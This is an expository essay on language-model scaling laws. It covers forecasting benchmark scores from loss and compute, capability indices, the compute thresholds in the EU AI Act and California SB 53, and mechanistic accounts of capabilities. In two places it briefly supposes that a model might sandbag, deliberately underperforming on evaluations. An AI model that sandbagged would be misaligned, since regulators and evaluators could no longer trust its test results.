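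For example, suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the right one a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, with the rest going to other text. A larger model gives the right one 4% and the wrong one 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it has doubled the probability of the right answer. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too, and these do not simply fall as models grow. For the same reason, a continuous metric is not always enough. The Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, followed compute better than accuracy did, but it did not restore the correlation lost by bringing in the wrong options.

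Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often loss could predict task performance. They reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed a nearly linear relationship between performance and a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

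Results on the same task could also differ between experiments. Scores on a test of common-sense questions followed an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, although the studies shared some training data and Lourie and colleagues compared them on the same measure of loss. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one reading test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code.

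These results come from two projects with fairly small models, so 39% is not an estimate for the tasks and models that matter most today. They show that one successful forecast is weak evidence that the next will succeed, unless the task and the set-up are the same. Combined scores are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. According to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, the study that Lourie and colleagues re-examined found clearer trends when it combined dozens of benchmarks. But an average can rise smoothly while its components move irregularly, so predicting it is little help to someone who wants to know about a single dangerous or valuable task.

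Forecasts also improve if one asks how well models can do with a given amount of compute instead of how well they usually do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered scores for thousands of open models that people had trained further after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of the models would not exceed. This boundary followed an S-shaped curve,

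$$q(C)=y_0+s\,\sigma(a+b\log_{10}C)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At $10^{24}$ operations, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The boundary was much steadier than base models' scores. With points ordered by compute, base models' scores dropped from one point to the next in about 30% of cases, and the boundary dropped in about 5%. Curves fitted to one period's models also described the next period's well on four of the six benchmarks, but later models exceeded the curve for mathematics.

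This is the best evidence here that compute limits what a model can do. The limit is a closer measure of capability than an average score, because many people had tried to get the most out of each base model. But it describes the best results across a population of models, so a particular model may fall far below it and a new method may exceed it. The researchers also checked later models only within the range of compute that earlier ones had covered, so the test does not show that the curve predicts results for models trained with more compute.

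### Estimating general ability from benchmarks

Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into performance, so some researchers leave compute out and start from the scores. Observational scaling laws, as Kearns explains, reduce a model's results on many benchmarks to a few numbers, and use those to predict its score on another task. If $S_m$ is the short list of numbers for model $m$, the prediction has roughly the form

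$$\text{score}_m=\sigma(w\cdot S_m+c)$$

with the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ fitted to models that have already taken the test. Within one family, $S_m$ should rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, so researchers can extend the line to a larger member of the family. The approach needs no new training runs, because results for many public models already exist.

Kearns's objection to latent factor models applies here too, since the main number this method extracts is largely a stand-in for model size. The method also doesn't account for measurement error, so its results can reflect the quirks of particular tests rather than capabilities.

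The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, goes further and gives each model a single number. In outline, it assumes that model $m$'s score on benchmark $j$ is

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-d_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $d_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty would score 50%. The statistical fit estimates all three quantities together from a large table of results with many gaps. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one that nobody gave the same tests, as long as other models link the two sets of tests.

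That solves a practical problem, since benchmarks become useless for comparison once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. But a single number cannot show that a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at law, so two models with equal scores on the index may have quite different capabilities. Like METR's time horizons, the index also depends entirely on behavioural tests. Any contamination or sandbagging in those tests affects the index too, and it cannot be used to assess a model that nobody has tested. Observational scaling laws and the index both extract more information from behavioural evaluation, but neither replaces it with facts about training.

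### Why compute has become a weaker guide

The relation between compute and capability changes as developers find better methods. An early example is Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with about the same compute. Wei and colleagues also noted that an ability may appear with less compute in models trained on better data. A conclusion that an ability requires a certain amount of compute can therefore go out of date.

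The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, but training now often includes reinforcement learning as well. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts at problems, which $6ND$ does not count if $D$ is the number of pretraining tokens. Reinforcement learning also trains the model to solve problems rather than to predict ordinary text, so loss on that text may not fall.

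Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on hard mathematics, where further training made a large difference. The boundary for mathematics also kept rising over time at the same pretraining compute. Better pretraining data could have contributed, so the result does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

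Finally, a developer or user can spend more compute when the model answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. On any one problem, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked why the average over a whole set of problems often improves much more slowly. They found that it follows

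$$-\log(\text{average success rate})\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

This happens because some problems have a tiny chance of being solved on each attempt, and after many attempts they make up nearly all the unsolved problems. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, only about 0.1% of problems would remain unsolved after ten attempts. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average share unsolved after $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$, which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100.

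The researchers used this to forecast from the spread of success rates on single attempts. On artificial data, their method estimated the exponent $b$ with about a tenth of the error of the usual approach. So this kind of scaling has regularities too, but they apply to one trained model and one set of problems. Two people using the same model, and therefore the same training compute, can get very different results if one of them runs a thousand attempts and can check them.

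### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has high-impact capabilities and so poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

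California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers must publish a report on each such model before releasing it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

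Chinchilla would fall below the European threshold by a factor of 17 and the Californian one by a factor of 170. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would use about $6\times10^{25}$ operations, which exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. Both laws count pretraining and later training, including reinforcement learning. Neither counts the compute used to answer users after release.

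The main argument for such a threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists. A rule based on test results would apply only after somebody had run the tests, and a model might sandbag them, but it cannot change how much compute went into training it. The threshold is also easy to check and does not affect most developers. Zhang and colleagues' boundary gives it some empirical support, because the best attainable scores rose quite consistently with compute.

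The argument against a compute threshold is that as methods improve, models below it can gain capabilities that once required more compute. If the compute needed for a certain capability fell threefold a year, a capability that first took $10^{26}$ operations would take about $10^{24}$ four years later. A small model trained for one dangerous purpose might never come near the threshold, and a model just below it could gain a great deal from tools or repeated attempts. The threshold can also cover large models that are inefficient and not especially capable. The science doesn't support a precise threshold either. The two thresholds differ by a factor of ten, while Mlodozeniec and Frei's equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by more than a factor of ten.

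These objections are strong if the threshold is read as a claim about what a model can do, but weaker if it is used to choose which models to examine first. For that purpose, some unnecessary examinations are acceptable, but missing a dangerous model is a serious failure. The AI Act partly allows for both errors. The Commission can designate a model below $10^{25}$ operations as posing a systemic risk, taking into account evidence such as benchmark results, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose one. SB 53 has no similar procedure for individual models, but it requires a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend updates.

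## Whether scale can explain a capability

A quantity can predict a capability without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Similarly, loss seems to predict test scores better than training compute does, but it only summarises how well a model predicts text. Developers can change loss only by changing something else, such as the model's size or its training data, and these are better candidates for an explanation.

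### Laws, causes and mechanisms

On the covering-law account of explanation, people explain an event by showing that it follows from a general law. For example, the pressure in a car tyre rises on a hot day because the pressure of a gas at fixed volume is proportional to its absolute temperature. A scaling law, which relates a model's size and amount of training data to its loss, could explain in the same way why Chinchilla predicts text as well as it does.

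But a fact can follow from a law without being explained by it. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation explains its result.

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation captures the difference. As Millière and Buckner explain it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else stays fixed. For example, lengthening a pole would lengthen its shadow, but moving a lamp to shorten the shadow would not shorten the pole.

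A mechanistic explanation goes further by describing the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published this account in 2000. For example, the pressure in a tyre rises with temperature because the air molecules strike the rubber harder. Knowing this mechanism also lets us predict that the simple gas law will fail at very high pressures, because it ignores the size of the molecules, which matters at those pressures. Craver later applied the idea to neuroscience, where mechanisms at several levels, from molecules to whole brain systems, help explain phenomena such as memory.

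Several explanations of a tyre's pressure can be true at once. A driver who wants to know why the pressure is higher than it was yesterday needs only to know that the temperature has risen. Similarly, scale might be enough to explain why one language model outperforms another.

### Scale as a cause

By Woodward's standard, the number of parameters and the amount of training data are causes of what a model can do. Developers choose both, and when they change one and keep the rest of the training setup the same, performance changes. Compute is harder to treat as a cause, because in pretraining it depends on both, so nobody can change it while keeping them fixed. Chinchilla also scored much better than Gopher with about the same compute. Saying that a model is better because it had more compute is therefore shorthand for an explanation in terms of size, data or both.

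*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that size matters even if data is unlimited. Under the Chinchilla scaling formula with corrected constants, the loss of a model with one billion parameters would approach 2.17 as its training data grew without limit. The formula gives Chinchilla itself a loss of 1.97, and a model would need about 11 billion parameters to reach that even with unlimited data. The researchers acknowledge that the formula may not hold so far beyond the data it was based on, so they also ran experiments.

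Researchers trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with examples of invented tasks inserted. In one task, 100 random tokens had a hidden order and the model had to compare two of them. In another, the model had to do modular addition with such tokens. The most frequent version of a task appeared about 1,000 times in each batch of training text, and the rarest about once in ten batches. The researchers held out half of the 10,000 possible examples to distinguish learning the task from memorising it. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks.

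This is good evidence that size can explain a specific capability, because the researchers varied size and frequency separately. They also investigated why size helps. In a small model, the parameter changes from training on common text tend to overwrite what the model has just learned about a rare task before it sees another example of that task. A larger model can represent the common text well and still have capacity left, so common text disturbs the rare task less. Measurements of the parameter changes fitted this explanation. In the 20-million-parameter model, common text often pushed the parameters along the direction that mattered for the comparison task, whereas in the billion-parameter model its effect was almost perpendicular to that direction.

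If models learn poorly because they forget between examples, the spacing of the examples should affect how well they learn. Researchers could not have predicted this from model size, the amount of data and the number of relevant examples alone; they also had to know the mechanism of learning. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in bunches, up to 100 batches apart, and models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer. Two models can therefore match on all three quantities yet differ in how well they learn a task. Huang and colleagues do not present this as a complete account of scaling, and they tested only two invented tasks on models much smaller than today's best.

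The content of the training data can explain more specific differences between models than the amount of data can. It explains why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked certain knowledge of biology, and why one model knows about baseball and another about baking. These explanations do not require tracing a circuit, but they do not show how the baseball model finds an answer, or whether it could answer a question unlike those in its data.

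### Same scale, different capabilities

Models with the same size and training data can acquire different capabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures.

Size still affected whether models learned to handle the longer sums. One-layer models never did, even when they were made wider, although they were perfect on sums of familiar length. Good results first appeared at three layers. Beyond that, the share of models scoring above 20% rose gradually with size, while the most common score jumped. A developer who trained only one model at each size might have seen a sudden breakthrough at a size that would have been different with other random seeds.

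The same thing happened with a real language model, the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5. The researchers reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. Another group scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When MMLU made up more than 20%, or when the model had 1.5 billion parameters, all the models scored around 25% or better. The jump from near zero to 25% therefore mostly reflects learning the answer format, not acquiring knowledge. Loss on the training text did not split into two groups, so it could not have been used to tell which models had learned the format.

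A third experiment had models turn English statements into questions. Most six-layer models followed the structure of the sentence and scored 100% on new sentences, but some moved the first auxiliary verb and scored zero. If nine models in ten score 100% and the tenth scores zero, the average is 90%, even though no model scores 90%.

Scale can be a cause of a capability even though chance plays a part, because under Woodward's definition a cause may change only the probability of its effect. Smoking explains why lung cancer is more common among smokers, although many smokers never get it. Similarly, size can explain why larger models are more likely to learn to add long numbers, but it cannot explain why one model learned and an otherwise identical one did not.

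The random seed is also a cause, since changing it changes the result, but it is a poor explanation because nobody can tell from a seed what the model will learn. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a study in which changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion could affect a network as much as replacing all its starting values. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular model can add 40-digit numbers would learn much more by testing it than by looking at its seed.

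### Power laws without capabilities

A smooth scaling curve also gives surprisingly little information about what a model has learned. An argument from early 2026 holds that such curves can arise from the covariance of the data alone, meaning the way that pairs of quantities vary together. Suppose that the data varies in many independent directions, and that the variance along direction $i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. A model that captures the first $n$ directions is left with an error of about

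$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+a)}\approx\frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

This is a power law, and it depends only on how quickly the variances shrink. Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully analysed a fuller version in 2022, using a model whose internal features were random, so it did not have to learn useful features to produce the familiar curve. One could imagine data with the same covariance as human language but none of its deeper structure. A larger model would predict that data better, in line with the power law, without gaining anything that people would call a capability.

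Two datasets can have identical covariances even when only one contains a rule that a model could learn. For example, each entry in both datasets could have three bits. In the first dataset, all three bits are independent and uniformly random. In the second, the first two bits are generated the same way, but the third is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The covariances are identical because every pair of bits is uncorrelated in both datasets.

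The example also suggests a reply. A model that learned XOR could predict the third bit perfectly, while one that used only covariance would have to guess, so their losses would differ even though the covariance is the same. The argument is therefore a good objection to inferring capabilities from the shape of a curve, but not to using the loss itself as evidence, because a model has to exploit more than covariance to reach a low enough loss on real text.

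The argument also leaves open the possibility that scale causes capabilities. Striking a match is a cause of a fire, even though the match lights only where there is oxygen. Scale may likewise produce capabilities only when the data contains something to learn. If so, an explanation of a capability has to mention both what the data contains and how much of it there is.

### Many skills behind one smooth curve

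Even if capabilities do drive the curve, it may not reveal which ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most often useful ones first. The share of predictions that use the $k$-th quantum follows a power law:

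$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss on the predictions that use it from $b$ to $a$. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of approximately

$$L_n\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, a model that has learned 10 quanta lacks the one it needs for about 5.8% of predictions, and a model that has learned 100 lacks it for about 0.6%. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, the loss also falls as a power law of model size. Each skill is learned suddenly, but the loss averages over so many skills that it appears to fall smoothly.

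The researchers built a task with 500 subtasks. In each one, a network must determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contains an odd number of ones. Some subtasks appear much more often than others. As the researchers increased the networks' size or training data, the average loss followed a power law, while individual subtasks went abruptly from unsolved to solved, roughly from most to least frequent.

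In this model, a capability can be needed too rarely to affect the curve noticeably. Suppose that one token in ten million requires three-digit addition, and that learning to add lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss then falls by 0.0000005. The best forecasts of loss for the largest Delphi models were off by 0.009 on average, about 18,000 times as much. So two models could have practically the same loss even though only one can add.

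The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, loss on some tokens fell suddenly at a particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. That could mean that most predictions use many quanta, or that there are no quanta and learning is gradual. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

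They also tried to find the quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how the model's parameters would change to predict each one better, assuming that similar changes indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups were quanta, their sizes should have fallen with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty the researchers put at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it. Taken at face value, −1.24 implies an $\alpha$ of 0.24, nearly three times the value they had measured from the loss.

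Later work has found other problems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups often do not correspond to recognisable skills, and that the model treats skills as independent when some build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the effect of size on loss but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports one part of the theory by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from assumptions about the data, but it suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel.

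The original model treats size and data as separate limits on the number of quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines these limits and counts only unique text, because repeating a document does not introduce new rare skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work that sorted a language model's examples into groups and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average loss. This finding supports the most important claim for evaluators, that a smooth average can conceal sudden changes, whether or not every skill is a quantum.

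### A rival explanation from superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) explain the same curve in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* without assuming that larger models have more skills. Their explanation starts from superposition, the overlap of features inside a network. They trained small networks to compress data with many features into $m$ dimensions and then reconstruct it.

When superposition was weak, the networks represented the most common features and ignored the rest. Loss then depended on how often the missing features occurred, much as in the quanta model. When superposition was strong, the networks represented all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. If many vectors of length 1 share $m$ dimensions and spread out as evenly as possible, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about

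$$\frac{1}{m}$$

Doubling the width therefore halves the interference and the loss it causes, unless a few features are far more common than the rest.

Language models seem to be in strong superposition. Across four model families, Liu and colleagues found that the part of the loss that depends on size fell as $m^{-0.91}$, close to the predicted $m^{-1}$. This test is stricter than fitting the quanta model, because the theory fixes the exponent in advance, while the quanta model can fit almost any exponent with a suitable choice of frequencies. But the theory concerns how a model represents tokens and leaves out the transformer layers, which presumably do most of the computation in tasks like addition. Liu and colleagues expect the layers to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added depth instead of width.

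The two theories have different implications for a small model that fails at a rare task. If the model lacks a quantum, no prompt will help. If it represents everything it needs but with too much interference, better elicitation might bring out the capability. Both theories predict a power law, so researchers can't tell from the scaling curve which is true of a given model. They would have to look inside it or try to elicit the capability.

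### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known case of researchers tying the arrival of an ability to a circuit. Two attention heads work in sequence to complete a repeated "Michael Jordan". At the first "Jordan", one head records that the previous token was "Michael". At the second "Michael", the induction head attends to the position with that record, which holds "Jordan", and raises the probability of "Jordan" as the next token.

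In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form during the same short period early in training when models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the design of a transformer so that the heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier. Removing the heads from small models without MLPs took away most of this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

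*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) applied this approach to Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and 154 checkpoints from each training run. One task was to complete a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. All the models with at least 160 million parameters eventually learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

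The researchers compared the last saved version of a model that failed with the first that succeeded, usually 1,000 training steps later. Some attention heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the previous token or the token to copy. The researchers then forced up to 16 heads in the earlier version to attend as they did in the later one, without changing any parameters. This recovered most of the improvement, and similar experiments worked on three other tasks, including choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

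The earlier version was therefore missing little besides the right attention patterns. This explains its failure better than its size does, since models of the same size succeeded with other seeds, and the same model succeeded soon afterwards. The experiment also helps explain the effect of size, because larger models learned the patterns sooner and more reliably. However, the researchers mostly tested a single prompt for each task and chose the heads with the largest effect on that prompt. The tasks also mostly involve finding and copying text, so attention patterns may matter less for capabilities that depend on stored facts.

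### Studying how a capability develops

Trott makes a more general case for such studies in *How a model got its weights*. Researchers usually examine a finished model, which tells them little about how it acquired its parameters. Developmental psychologists learn about language by observing how children acquire it, and the order in which a model acquires abilities may be similarly informative. Trott describes work by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who found that small models first predict words based on overall frequency, then on the previous word, and then on progressively longer sequences. The same loss curve covers all these stages.

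Tracking a mechanism and a behaviour during training can also strengthen a claim about what the mechanism does. Trott and a colleague studied how models distinguish the "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from the one in "friendly lamb". In a small model, two attention heads began to attend to the word before "lamb" at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings. To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers disabled the heads at each saved stage of training. This had no effect before the ability appeared and impaired it afterwards. The effect was smaller in larger models, where other heads seemed to do similar work.

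These approaches differ in what they explain. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, classifies explanations by the level of organisation they describe, their mode of analysis, the period they cover and how widely they generalise. Much of the disagreement over whether scale explains capabilities disappears once the question is specific enough.

| Question about a capability | What can answer it | Example |
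|---|---|---|
| Why do larger models have it more often? | Size, and how size affects learning | Common text overwrites rare tasks less in larger models |
| Why does one model have it when another of the same size does not? | The content of the data, or chance differences in training | Filtered models lack certain biology |
| Why did it appear when it did? | Changes inside the model during training | Heads learned to find and copy earlier tokens |
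| How does the model produce its answer? | The mechanism | Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough sum with the last digit |

Scale cannot show which method a model uses, because models of the same size trained on the same data can use different methods. Tracing the mechanism in a finished model does not explain why training produced it. Neither approach yet explains why one random seed leads to the right attention patterns while another, with the same model size and data, never does.
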